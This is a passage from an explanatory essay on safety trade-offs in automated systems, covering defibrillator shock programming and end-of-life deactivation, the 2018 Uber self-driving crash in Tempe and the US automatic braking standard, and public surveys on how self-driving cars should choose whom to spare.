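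*Mortality reduction in relation to implantable cardioverter defibrillator programming* (Ruwald, Schuger and colleagues, 2014) examined all 71 deaths. Patients who received inappropriate therapy died at 2.61 times the rate of other patients, and those who received appropriate shocks died at 6.32 times the rate. Patients who received only appropriate pacing had no higher risk. These ratios do not prove that shocks killed anyone, because a failing heart makes both dangerous rhythms and death more likely.

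The analysis also gives a reason to doubt that therapies explain most of the difference. After adjustment for pacing and shocks, the death rate with conventional programming was still twice that with high-rate programming, compared with about 2.2 times (1 / 0.45) in the trial's unadjusted results. If pacing and shocks had caused most of the extra deaths, the adjustment should have brought the ratio much closer to 1.

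The reduction in deaths also looks suspiciously large. High-rate programming spared about 16 in 100 patients an inappropriate therapy, and 3.4 fewer in 100 died. If inappropriate therapy caused the whole difference, it killed about one in five of the patients whom high-rate programming would have spared it, and most of them had received only pacing. Adding the 13 in 100 whose ventricular rhythms were treated needlessly lowers this to about one in nine, which still seems very high. Chance probably made the benefit look larger than it is.

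### An apparent trade-off and a real one

Doctors can choose between these settings without knowing the cause. In the trial, the restrained settings were at least as good as the alternative both at sparing patients needless treatment and at protecting them from sudden death. Before the trial, doctors seemed to have to trade one of these goals against the other, and a patient who dreaded shocks would have wanted different programming from one who dreaded dying. On the trial's evidence, both patients should want the restrained settings, unless they worry a great deal about the possible increase in fainting.

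A trade-off is real when each remaining option is better than the others in some way. More evidence can then show how much a patient gains and loses with each option, but not which gain is worth more.

Whether a longer wait before a shock involves a trade-off depends on the heart rate. At 180 beats per minute, extending the wait from 2.5 to 60 seconds caused no increase in deaths that the trial could detect. At 250 beats per minute, a 60-second wait could leave a patient without circulation for most of a minute, so the delayed programming allowed only 2.5 seconds. Somewhere between these settings, waiting longer begins to cause deaths, and doctors and patients then have to weigh that risk against the harm of unnecessary shocks.

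Later work suggests that defibrillators can safely leave faster rhythms untreated than doctors once assumed. *The Defibrillation Conundrum* describes a registry of more than 500 primary-prevention patients whose devices treated only rhythms above 220 beats per minute. Of these patients, 1.9% had symptoms from an untreated rhythm between 170 and 220, and the researchers attributed no deaths to the programming. A registry has no comparison group, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial.

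### Settings and shock rates since the trial

Arthur Moss, who led MADIT-RIT, expected doctors to reprogram their patients' devices. In NEJM CardioExchange's *A New Era in ICD Therapy* (2012), he recommended the high-rate settings because they were simpler and patients with them had fared best, though he said he would welcome confirmation from another trial. A randomised trial, ADVANCE III, then supported longer waits. Its standard devices acted after 18 of 24 beats were fast, and the others after 30 of 40. *Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks* reports that the longer count reduced inappropriate shocks without causing more fainting.

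*2019 HRS/EHRA/APHRS/LAHRS focused update to 2015 expert consensus statement* (Stiles, Fauchier and colleagues, 2020) updated heart-rhythm societies' 32 recommendations on these choices, which come with translations into settings for each manufacturer's devices. Noordman and colleagues describe a wait of 30 beats before treatment as a common setting. At 200 beats per minute that takes nine seconds, so most treatment still starts within ten. Some doctors set a longer wait. The trial report *Early substrate-based catheter ablation vs. antiarrhythmic drug therapy for ventricular tachyarrhythmias* recommended a 30-second wait for rhythms from 170 up to 240 beats per minute, and the device's normal, shorter wait at 240 or above. Its patients had survived a heart attack and had ventricular rhythms that needed treatment, whereas patients in MADIT-RIT had no history of such rhythms.

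With modern programming, about 7% of patients receive an inappropriate shock within four years, according to a trial that Noordman and colleagues cite. Newer hardware can raise the rate again. *Performance and Safety of the Extravascular Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator Through Long-Term Follow-Up* (Friedman, Murgatroyd and colleagues, 2024) reports on a device whose wire lies under the breastbone instead of inside a vein. This placement avoids blood vessel injuries and bloodstream infections, but 9.8% of patients received an inappropriate shock within one year and 17.5% within three.

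In about half of those episodes, the device had counted electrical signals from the upper chambers as extra heartbeats. Signals from other muscles caused another quarter. A wire outside the heart is safer in some ways but picks up more noise, so the designers gave up some accuracy for that safety. Most of the affected patients needed only a check and new settings, and 30 of the 41 whom doctors treated without surgery had no further inappropriate shock during follow-up. The study had no comparison group, and several of its authors work for the manufacturer, Medtronic.

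Children have a similar problem. *Implantable Cardioverter‐Defibrillators in Children* (Bjeloševič, Olejník and colleagues, 2026) reviewed all 49 young people who received an ICD at Slovakia's national centre over 14 years. Of these, 27% received appropriate shocks and 22% received inappropriate ones, some because a child's heart was racing during exercise. None of the ten primary-prevention patients received an appropriate shock, although two of them died of their underlying heart disease. Because there were only ten, the true share of such patients who would need a shock within the median follow-up of two years could still be as high as one in four. Even so, their families accepted the risk of surgery and needless shocks for a benefit that none of the ten had yet received.

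Better settings also help only if someone programs them into the device. Far more people carry an ICD first programmed before the trials than receive a new one each year.

### What an "appropriate" shock proves

A shock is called "appropriate" if the device correctly identified a ventricular rhythm, even if the patient didn't need the shock. People often take the word to mean that the shock saved a life. Noordman and colleagues add a third category, unnecessary therapy, for treating a ventricular rhythm that would have ended harmlessly. They cite one estimate that about 35% of ventricular tachycardias end on their own, and another that fewer than a third of ICD therapies save a life.

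De Sensi and colleagues make a similar argument about the wearable defibrillator, a vest for people at temporary risk. Unlike most ICDs, the vest lets a conscious patient stop a shock by pressing buttons. In a European registry of 781 patients, 10 received appropriate shocks, while 22 stopped 47 shocks between them. Recordings showed that 24 of the 47 episodes were sustained ventricular tachycardias. If the patients had not pressed the buttons, those 24 shocks would also have counted as appropriate, although the patients were awake and able to refuse them. Nobody knows how each episode would have ended without any treatment, and some may have become dangerous later.

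Even a shock that ends a deadly rhythm may not extend the patient's life. In a randomised trial of the vest, 20 patients received an appropriate shock, and six of them died within 90 days. Two older trials, DINAMIT and IRIS, tested ICDs implanted soon after a heart attack. In DINAMIT, 12 patients with the device died of a rhythm disorder, compared with 29 without it, but overall deaths were almost the same. In IRIS, 116 patients died with the device and 117 without it.

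These results apply to the first weeks after a heart attack, when patients often die of causes that a shock cannot treat. Large trials have shown that ICDs prolong life in other groups of patients. Those trials compared deaths with and without the device, which is much better evidence of benefit than a count of appropriate shocks.

### How much pain for how much survival

Suppose future trials find the point beyond which waiting longer to shock increases deaths. Past that point, a longer wait would spare 50 in every 1,000 patients a needless shock each year, but one more patient would die. The choice depends on how heavily the patient weighs one harm against the other. The same person might weigh them differently at 55 and at 85, when a rescue is likely to add fewer years of life.

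The few patients researchers have asked mostly accept the pain. *Attitudes of older adults with serious competing health risks* reports that 40 of 44 older people with other serious illnesses would "definitely" choose their ICD again. But many understood its risks and benefits poorly, and some had left the decision to their doctor. In *The development of a decision aid for shared decision making*, ten Dutch patients described shocks as painful but acceptable. Half said they had felt they had no choice or had relied on the doctor's judgement.

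Both groups are small, and nearly everyone in them had already agreed to an implant. Their answers are about having a device at all. A patient could want an ICD and still prefer that it wait longer before shocking, and neither study shows how many would.

### Shocks to patients who are awake

The question is harder for people who also have a left ventricular assist device, a pump that moves blood for a failing heart. The pump can keep them conscious during fibrillation, so they feel every shock. *Incessant Ventricular Fibrillation in a Patient with a Left Ventricular Assist Device* (Noordman, Rienstra and Maass, 2026) describes a 71-year-old woman who arrived at hospital in fibrillation, awake and lucid, after many painful shocks had failed to stop it. She had first had tachycardia, an abnormally fast heart rhythm, which turned into fibrillation after one of the shocks. She kept reliving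 the shocks at night.

Doctors restored her rhythm with drugs and an external defibrillator. She asked them to switch off the ICD's shocks, and they did so after explaining the possible consequences. Nearly two months later she returned, still conscious, and the device's records showed six weeks of continuous fibrillation. Doctors could no longer stop it for more than a moment, and she died at home two months later of end-stage heart disease.

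Her ICD already had fairly restrained settings. It treated rhythms above 200 beats per minute only after 60 beats, twice the usual number. The doctors suggest that a longer wait might have avoided the first shock, but no ordinary delay would last through six weeks of fibrillation. The device measured her heart's rhythm, not her blood flow, which the pump was maintaining.

The conflict between prolonging life and avoiding pain may be smaller than it seems. One study that the doctors cite found that an ICD did not help patients with such pumps live longer. If larger studies find the same, there is no survival benefit to weigh against the pain. Lasting fibrillation can still cause blood clots and organ failure, but a hospital can often treat it with an external shock while the patient is sedated. An alarm that sends the patient to hospital might then protect her as well as an automatic shock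 would.

Noordman and colleagues had earlier proposed a phone or watch app through which the device would warn other ICD patients before treating them. A patient who felt well could press a button to stop the treatment. The alert would return every 10 seconds during the first minute and less often after that. If the patient did not respond, treatment would go ahead. Doctors could set a heart rate above which the button no longer worked.

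Pressing the button would show that the patient is conscious, which is evidence that enough blood is reaching the brain. It would also let the patient refuse treatment. Someone with a heart pump may be wide awake while the rhythm slowly damages her organs, so her pressing the button would be little evidence about the danger, though she would still be refusing the shock. The app remains hypothetical, and its designers list several risks. An alarm could distract a driver, some patients would find the choice frightening, and a bystander or hacker could stop a shock that the patient needed.

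### Switching off shocks near death

An ICD cannot detect whether its wearer is dying of something else, so it may shock a person in the last hours of cancer, when the shock can only prolong dying. In a Swedish study of devices removed after death, 35% of patients had a ventricular tachycardia in their last hour, although most had an ICD for secondary prevention and so were especially prone to such rhythms.

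A setting that was right for ten years becomes wrong when the patient comes to value comfort more than survival, and no sensor can detect that change. *Operational Ethics in the Cardiovascular Intensive Care Unit* notes that professional societies recommend discussing deactivation as part of end-of-life planning. *Multidisciplinary Approach to Ventricular Arrhythmias in the CICU* says that guidelines treat deactivation as ethically and legally distinct from assisted suicide or euthanasia. Switching off the shocks withdraws a treatment that has become a burden and lets the illness take its course.

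Many people still die with the shocks switched on. In *Shifting paradigms in ICD tachytherapy deactivation in the final phase of life*, al Jaff, Egorova and colleagues (2026) reviewed 1,606 ICD patients of a Dutch hospital who died between 2006 and 2022. Doctors had switched off treatment for fast rhythms in 42% of them. The yearly share rose from 7% in 2006 to 59% in 2022, mostly before 2015. A third of the deactivations took place on the last day of life.

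The share should not reach 100%, because some deaths are sudden and some patients want to keep the shocks. Leaving out sudden deaths and deaths of unknown cause raises it from 42% to about 50%. It was 59% among patients who died of cancer but 45% among those who died of heart failure. Heart failure tends to worsen and improve many times, which makes it hard for a doctor to judge when a patient is close to death.

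These figures count deactivations, so they don't measure how often doctors raise the question. A patient who considered it and kept the shocks is counted the same as one whom nobody asked. Al Jaff and colleagues list reasons why doctors may not raise it, including lack of time and experience. Patients also tend to overestimate how much the device prolongs their lives.

The conversation is also difficult for patients. *Cardiac implantable electronic device upgrades and downgrades*, a consensus statement from heart-rhythm societies, advises doctors to let patients voice fears such as "are you giving up on me?" It recommends involving carers and palliative specialists, and reviewing at follow-up whether the ICD still makes sense. It also suggests that, where appropriate, doctors mention at the first implantation that the patient need not replace the device when its battery runs out. Up to 15%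 of patients who are not near the end of life would consider not replacing it. In the Dutch records, 173 patients had a replacement operation in their last year of life, and each operation was a chance for doctors to ask whether the patient still wanted to be shocked.

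## The 2018 Tempe crash and the rules on automatic braking

A defibrillator harms its patient whether it shocks needlessly or waits too long, but a car's braking errors usually harm different people. Braking needlessly endangers the people in the car and the driver behind, while failing to brake may kill a pedestrian.

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own sensors and driving software. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The fullest account of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates accidents without assigning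 legal blame.

### The last six seconds

The car was travelling at 44 mph in a 45 mph zone when its radar first detected Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before the impact and about 350 feet (107 metres) away. The software then reclassified her repeatedly.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
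| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between standing still and travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, collision imminent |

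The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from the usual goal of its class. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, usually continues along that lane. But each time the classification changed, the software discarded the earlier positions and treated Herzberg as a newly detected object. It therefore predicted either that she would stay where she was or that she would travel along the next lane. It did not predict that she would be in the car's path until 1.5 seconds before the impact, when it planned to steer around her. By 1.2 seconds before the impact, there was no longer room to do so.

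Discarding the earlier positions may have been meant to prevent unnecessary braking. If the sensors mistake a parked van and a cyclist passing it for one object, joining their positions produces a movement that never happened, and the car may brake for it. But in Tempe, the pedestrian's successive positions would have shown something crossing the road towards the car's lane, and discarding them hid that movement.

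The software also did not treat crossing outside a crosswalk as a likely goal for a pedestrian. It could still predict such a crossing if it tracked someone steadily and classified them as a pedestrian throughout, but it never classified Herzberg as one. Operators told investigators that they routinely saw people crossing between junctions, and Uber trained them to watch for it.

### One second of "action suppression"

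Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which the car could avoid a collision only by exceeding one of two limits. The first was a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared (m/s²), about 0.71 times the acceleration of gravity. The second was that deceleration could increase by no more than 5 m/s² each second (5 m/s³), so the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach the first limit.

When the software detected an emergency, it withheld braking for one second, a period Uber called "action suppression". Meanwhile, the software checked whether the danger was real and searched for another path, and the operator could take over. Uber told the NTSB that it feared false alarms would make the car perform extreme manoeuvres unnecessarily.

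If braking within the two limits could still prevent the collision, the car then braked as hard as the limits allowed. If it could not, the car sounded an alert and began to slow gradually, rather than braking hard to make the collision less severe.

Uber had some reason to worry that needless braking would get its test cars hit from behind. The cars had been in 37 other crashes and incidents in autonomous mode since September 2016, and in 25 of them another vehicle had hit the test car from behind. These figures do not show how many of the 25 followed a false alarm.

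The harm done by a delay depends on how much time is left, as with a defibrillator. The car was travelling at 43.2 mph, or about 19 metres a second, and only about 22 metres remained before impact when the software detected the emergency.

Uber's decision not to brake hard merely to soften a crash is harder to defend. Hard braking prevents less harm when a crash is unavoidable, but it still prevents some. Uber's design gave almost no weight to that benefit. It also made the car's behaviour change abruptly, because the car would brake as hard as allowed if that was just enough to prevent a collision, but only gently if it was a metre or two closer. Planning software can avoid such a jump by weighing the risk of each possible path.

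The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing a manoeuvre may be reasonable in a system still under development. It criticised Uber for combining this delay with a design that would not brake just to make a crash less severe, which left fewer safeguards if anything else failed.

### How much harder braking would have helped

The following figures are rough estimates of how much each setting mattered. The author calculated them from the speeds in the NTSB's table, and the NTSB did not publish them. They assume an idealised case in which braking starts 1.2 seconds before the actual impact, at 43.2 mph (19.3 metres per second) and 22 metres from the point of impact, and the brakes respond without delay.

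With immediate braking at 7 m/s², the square of the impact speed is 19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22, or about 65, so the impact speed is about 8 metres per second (18 mph).

With the build-up limit, the car's speed after t seconds is 19.3 − 2.5t² metres per second. The car covers the 22 metres in about 1.2 seconds, before the brakes reach their maximum, and hits her at about 35 mph.

| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Impact speed |
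|---|---|
| What the car actually did | 39 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², building up at 5 m/s³ | about 35 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², building up at 20 m/s³ | about 24 mph |
| 7 m/s² immediately | about 18 mph |
| 9 m/s² immediately, close to what police found the car could achieve on that road | stops about a metre short |

Removing action suppression alone would have reduced the impact speed by only about 4 mph, from 39 mph to 35. The car was already slowing gently for a planned turn, which lowers that estimate to about 31 mph. The limit on build-up made a larger difference than the one-second delay. At 18 mph, the car would have had about a fifth of its kinetic energy at 39 mph, compared with about four fifths at 35 mph.

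The last row is the most optimistic, because real brakes take a moment to respond. With a delay of a tenth of a second, the car would have hit her at about 7 mph.

Earlier recognition would have helped more than any of these changes. At 44.6 mph, the car needed about 42 metres to stop within both of Uber's limits, and 2.5 seconds before the impact it still had about 47 metres. If the software had predicted her path correctly at that point, the car could have stopped in time without treating the situation as an emergency.

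### Switching off Volvo's emergency braking

The Volvo came from the factory with a system that warned the driver of a collision and then braked automatically, including for pedestrians and cyclists. Uber's modifications switched it off whenever Uber's own software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other. The brakes also had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's if both sent them.

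These were real problems, and two systems sending the brakes conflicting commands can be dangerous. But Uber removed a working safeguard without replacing everything it did. For example, Uber's system would not brake to make a collision less severe, as Volvo's could.

Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. Its system avoided her in 17 of them, often because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, the car hit her at under 10 mph. Real conditions are rarely as favorable as in this simulation, which assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and Volvo had an interest in a good result. The car was also going slightly faster than 43 mph, the highest speed at which the system could respond to pedestrians.

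Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-safety organisation, ran an independent track test with the same model of car at the same speed as in the crash, using a moving dummy pushing a bicycle. The automatic braking system either avoided the dummy or slowed the car considerably before impact. It probably would have prevented Herzberg's death or at least given her a much better chance of surviving.

### Why the human fallback failed

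Uber relied on the operator to handle emergencies that the software could not. But the car did not alert her when action suppression began. It alerted her 0.2 seconds before the impact, and she took the wheel with 0.02 seconds left.

An alert when the system began suppressing braking would have given the safety driver just over a second, little time to look up and understand what was happening. An earlier warning would have been much more useful, even if less certain. A needless beep does far less harm than a needless emergency stop, so the threshold for warning can be much lower than the threshold for braking. In Volvo's simulation, the warning came 2.5 seconds before impact and the braking 1.4 seconds before. Designers cannot warn about everything, because people learn to ignore frequent false alarms, as pilots did with early ground-proximity warnings.

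The operator was looking down for most of the last six seconds before the crash. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she had looked towards where she kept it for 34% of the time the car was moving. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see Herzberg and start to respond, enough to prevent the crash. Street lights lit Herzberg's path, and nothing blocked the view.

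The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also described her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop monitoring a machine that usually works. Research in aviation and industry shows that people are more likely to miss failures when failures are rare. A human is therefore a poor safeguard for software that needs one only occasionally.

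Uber could have expected this problem. Until the autumn of 2017, each car carried two people, one watching the road and the other recording notable events. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. A tablet made recording easier, but the operator had to look away from the road to use it. She also had nobody beside her to notice if she became distracted.

Each car also had a camera facing the operator, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings. Even so, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018, and it retrained nine and dismissed the other nine. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos before the crash.

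### Safety culture and Uber's changes

The NTSB found that Uber contributed to the crash by assessing risks poorly, supervising its operators ineffectively and doing too little about their complacency, all of which it traced to an inadequate safety culture. Uber's self-driving group employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety division and no manager whose only job was to assess the risk of testing on public roads. The NTSB also cited Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing, as contributing factors.

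Changing one setting would have left most of these weaknesses in place. Uber stopped its road tests the day after the crash and resumed them in December 2018 with many changes:

- The software keeps an object's earlier positions when its classification changes, and it allows for people crossing away from crosswalks.
- Action suppression is gone, and the car brakes hard even if it can only soften a collision.
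- Braking can build up at 20 m/s³, four times the old limit.
- Volvo's warning and braking systems stay on. Uber changed its radar frequencies and worked with Volvo to decide which system has priority.
- Two people ride in each car, and a camera system sounds a chime if the one in the driver's seat looks away for several seconds.
- A separate safety department oversees training and operational safety.

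Uber simulated the crash with newer software, which recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time to avoid her. This is encouraging, but Uber had developed that software knowing what had gone wrong in Tempe, so a different crash would be a harder test.

Uber also reported that removing action suppression did not increase false alarms, but it had resumed testing on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. At that speed, a car has more time to check a possible danger and a needless stop is less dangerous, so the result does not show that Uber could have removed the delay as safely at 45 mph in Tempe.

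### The federal standard for automatic braking

Uber was free to switch off Volvo's emergency braking partly because no federal standard required cars to have it. Uber said it left on every system that federal standards did require, so a standard for automatic braking might have led it to solve the radar problem before the crash rather than after.

Congress ordered such a standard in 2021. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, issued it in May 2024 as Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) No. 127. It applies to new cars and light trucks weighing up to 10,000 pounds. National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* sets out the main requirements:

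- The car must be able to avoid a vehicle ahead in its lane at speeds up to 62 mph.
- It must brake automatically when a collision with a vehicle is imminent, at speeds up to 90 mph.
- It must detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness, and brake for them at speeds up to 45 mph.

The car must also warn the driver. Between 62 and 90 mph, it has to brake even if it cannot avoid the collision, which is the opposite of Uber's policy in 2018.

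Most new cars already have some form of automatic braking. Twenty carmakers promised in 2016 to fit it voluntarily, and by the end of 2023 each had done so in at least 95% of its vehicles. The standard matters mainly because it sets how well automatic braking must perform.

The rule also limits false interventions, though much less extensively. The car drives at 50 mph over a steel plate like those that cover roadworks in one test, and between two parked cars in the other. In both, the automatic system must not add 0.25 g or more to any braking by the driver, where g is the acceleration of gravity.

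These tests cover two known causes of false braking, but there are many others. Land Line's *NHTSA*, a news report for truckers, mentions drivers who blamed overpass shadows and guardrails on curves. It also describes an NHTSA investigation into 18 complaints that Freightliner trucks had braked with no obstacle in the road, sometimes stopping completely in a traffic lane. The standard doesn't cover heavy trucks, which have different brakes, but the complaints show how varied the causes can be. A car could pass both tests and still brake needlessly several times a year.

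### The money value of a life

NHTSA estimated that the standard would save at least 360 lives and prevent at least 24,000 injuries a year. It put the cost at $354 million a year and the net benefit at $5.82 billion to $7.26 billion over the vehicles' lifetimes, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a French translation of a Reuters report.

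Regulators compare deaths with costs using the value of a statistical life, which they estimate from what people pay, or give up in wages, to reduce small risks to themselves. If 100,000 people would each pay $130 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $13 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation's general guidance uses a similar figure, $13.2 million for 2023. The figure applies to small risks spread over many people, so it does not justify killing a particular person to save that amount.

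At that value, saving 360 lives is worth almost $4.8 billion, about 13 times the yearly cost of the standard. The exact value hardly affects the decision, because the standard costs just under $1 million per life saved ($354 million divided by 360), even if the 24,000 injuries are ignored. If NHTSA's estimates are right, the standard should be worth its cost to anyone who values a life at more than that.

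A stronger objection is that the method values safety by what people would pay to protect themselves, but car buyers pay for automatic braking and pedestrians receive much of the protection. Adding up the benefits also hides any harm from needless braking. Suppose the standard saved 360 people a year but needless braking killed 20 others. The net figure would be 340 lives saved, but the 20 would have died so that other people could be safer. Menon and Alexander argue that such transfers of risk need their own justification, and their argument applies here too.

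### The carmakers' objections

In June 2024, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents most large carmakers, and several manufacturers asked NHTSA to reconsider the standard. They mainly argue that cars cannot reliably avoid collisions at up to 62 mph with available technology. They also expect the standard to raise prices and frustrate drivers. The alliance's president, John Bozzella, has since argued that cars meeting the standard would drive unpredictably and that manufacturers might withdraw some models from sale.

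Simple physics partly supports the complaint about unpredictable braking. To avoid hitting a stationary vehicle, a car that can brake at 9 m/s² must start braking about 0.75 seconds before it would otherwise hit the vehicle at 30 mph, and about 1.5 seconds before at 62 mph. A driver who swerves needs roughly 0.9 seconds to move two metres sideways at either speed, assuming a sideways acceleration of 5 m/s².

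At 30 mph, the system can therefore wait until the driver has missed the last chance to steer clear. At 62 mph, it has to brake while the driver still has about 0.6 seconds to begin a swerve, so it will sometimes interrupt someone who was about to change lanes. Auto GCAS avoids most such conflicts because pilots normally pull up before the system has to act, but drivers often steer around obstacles at the last moment. Better sensors can make false detections rarer, but they cannot establish for certain what the driver is about to do.

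The carmakers' argument is about how often the braking will annoy drivers, and it does not show that the braking would cause more harm than it prevents. A needless stop does almost no harm on an empty road but could cause a serious crash on a busy motorway. The carmakers' case would be stronger with figures on how many false stops they expect and how many would cause injuries.

NHTSA replied in November 2024 and changed little. The Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) records that the agency clarified the requirements for warning signals, corrected an error in one pedestrian test and removed superfluous wording from another. It rejected the carmakers' other requests. Bozzella called the decision "disastrous", and in January 2025 the alliance challenged the standard in a federal appeals court. The following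 month, the court put the case on hold at the new Trump administration's request so that the government could review the standard.

### Where the standard stands at the end of 2026

On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed extending the deadline for large carmakers by two years, to 1 September 2031, and the deadline for small manufacturers from September 2030 to September 2032. The existing 2029 and 2030 deadlines remain in force unless NHTSA adopts a final rule to change them. The title of NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* suggests the change is final, and several news reports described it that way. The lawsuit is still pending.

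NHTSA now says the technology has progressed less than the agency expected. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that preliminary tests of 2025 models found problems at high speeds and in low light. NHTSA also fears that manufacturers may be unable to certify some cars by 2029 and so could not legally sell them.

The campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety calls the delay unnecessary and dangerous. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes the group's complaint that the government is speeding up approval of self-driving cars, which also depend on automatic braking. The two policies may be compatible, because self-driving cars often carry more expensive sensors than ordinary cars. But the government would have to show that those sensors solve the problems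 it has found at high speed and in the dark, the conditions in which Uber's car failed.

If NHTSA's estimate of 360 lives saved a year is right, two more years of cars with weaker automatic braking could eventually lead to about 720 more deaths. The number would be lower if carmakers improve their systems anyway, or if they could not have met the original deadline. A later deadline could also prevent some of the harm caused by false braking.

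The proposal would clarify the permitted variation in test speeds and add checks that a car can detect faults in its braking system and alert the driver, according to FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years*. SlashGear's *NHTSA Proposes A New Deadline For Mandatory Automatic Emergency Brakes* reports that NHTSA is also inviting data on whether unexpected braking creates significant safety risks. Carmakers are well placed to supply those data because they can record when their cars brake and what the sensors detected, but they also have an interest in a weaker standard.

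## The Moral Machine survey of whom a car should spare

In Tempe, the car could have protected Elaine Herzberg by braking earlier and harder, at little risk to anyone else. Much of the public debate about self-driving cars instead concerns dilemmas in which every action harms someone. For example, a car's brakes fail, and it must either hit the pedestrians ahead or swerve into a wall and kill its passenger. Several research groups have asked the public what the car should do.

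### Cars people approve of and cars they would buy

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reports six online surveys of Americans, who were paid 25 cents each. It calls a car utilitarian if it minimises total deaths, even by killing its own passengers, and protective if it saves its passengers whatever the harm to others.

| Survey | Participants | Question | Result |
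|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 182 | Is it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians? | 76% said yes |
| 2 | 451 | Should the car sacrifice its passenger to save between 1 and 100 pedestrians? | 23% approved for one pedestrian, and approval rose with the number saved |
| 3 | 259 | How likely are you to buy each car, if a relative is riding with you? (1–100) | Median 19 for utilitarian, 50 for protective |
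| 4 | 267 | How many of 100 points do you give a car that kills its passenger to save ten people? | Median 50 for morality, 50 as a car for others, 33 as a car to buy |
| 5 | 376 | Should the law enforce such sacrifices? (0–100) | Average below 50 in every scenario |
| 6 | 393 | How likely are you to buy a self-driving car with and without such a law? (0–100) | Median 21 with it, 59 without |

Participants approved of utilitarian cars and wanted other people to have them, but preferred for themselves a car that protects its passengers. Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, in which everyone gains if all cooperate but each person gains by not cooperating.

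In a hypothetical town of a million people, everyone walks and rides equally often, and ten times a year a car must kill either its one passenger or ten pedestrians. If every car is protective, 100 pedestrians die each year. If every car is utilitarian, ten passengers die, so each person's yearly risk falls from 100 in a million to 10 in a million. But anyone who then switches to a protective car escapes almost all of the remaining risk, and the extra deaths fall on others. Switching also lowers a person's risk by the same 10 in a million if everyone else already has a protective car. Each resident therefore has a selfish reason to switch whatever the others do, and if they all switch, 100 people a year die again.

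Governments often solve such problems by law, for example by requiring vaccinations for schoolchildren. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that a law might backfire here by making people put off buying self-driving cars. They cite an estimate that these cars could prevent up to 90% of crashes. If self-driving cars cut a country's road deaths from 1,000 a year to 100, and utilitarian programming cut them further to 95, delaying the cars by one year would lead to as many extra deaths as the programming would prevent in 180 years.

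The surveys may exaggerate how much such a law would deter buyers. Participants had just imagined a crash that killed them or a relative, whereas a buyer in the made-up town would face an extra risk of 10 in a million. But Bonnefon and colleagues expect even very rare cases to attract a lot of publicity, which could affect buyers in the same way as the survey questions. They also note that public attitudes were still forming and could change.

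In the made-up town, the same people ride and walk. But Berkey, in *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic*, expects wealthier people to own most of the early self-driving cars, so programming that protects occupants would shift risk from richer road users to poorer ones. He argues that it would be wrong for any firm to be the first to sell a car that systematically favours its occupants, but he thinks that once one firm does, its competitors would probably be permitted to follow. Manufacturers would then face a social dilemma of their own, since one firm's breach would release the others from the rule.

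### How the Moral Machine generated its scenarios

Bonnefon and his two co-authors then helped build a much larger survey, the Moral Machine, which opened as a website in June 2016. Visitors saw a self-driving car with failed brakes and clicked on whichever of two possible outcomes they preferred. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries, dependencies and territories.

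The scenarios varied nine attributes. Six described the possible victims: species (humans or pets), number, age, gender, fitness and social status. The other three were whether the car had to swerve to spare them, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. The software built most scenarios in three steps:

1. It picked one of the six attributes of the victims. For age, it drew up to five pairs of characters who differed only in age, such as a boy and a man.
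2. It put the younger member of each pair in one group and the older member in the other. For number, it made two identical groups and added extra characters to one of them.
3. It chose at random which group would die if the car stayed on course, whether one group was inside the car, and what the crossing signals showed.

A session had 13 scenarios, two for each of the six attributes and one completely random. The three steps could produce about 26 million different scenarios.

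Because the software varied the attributes at random, other differences between the groups evened out over millions of answers. The researchers could therefore measure the effect of age, for example, by subtracting the share of cases in which people spared the older group from the share in which they spared the younger group. The difference was 0.49. One of the two groups always died, so the shares add up to 100%, and people spared the younger group about 74.5% of the time and the older group about 25.5%. The preference for staying on course over swerving was only 0.06, or 53% to 47%.

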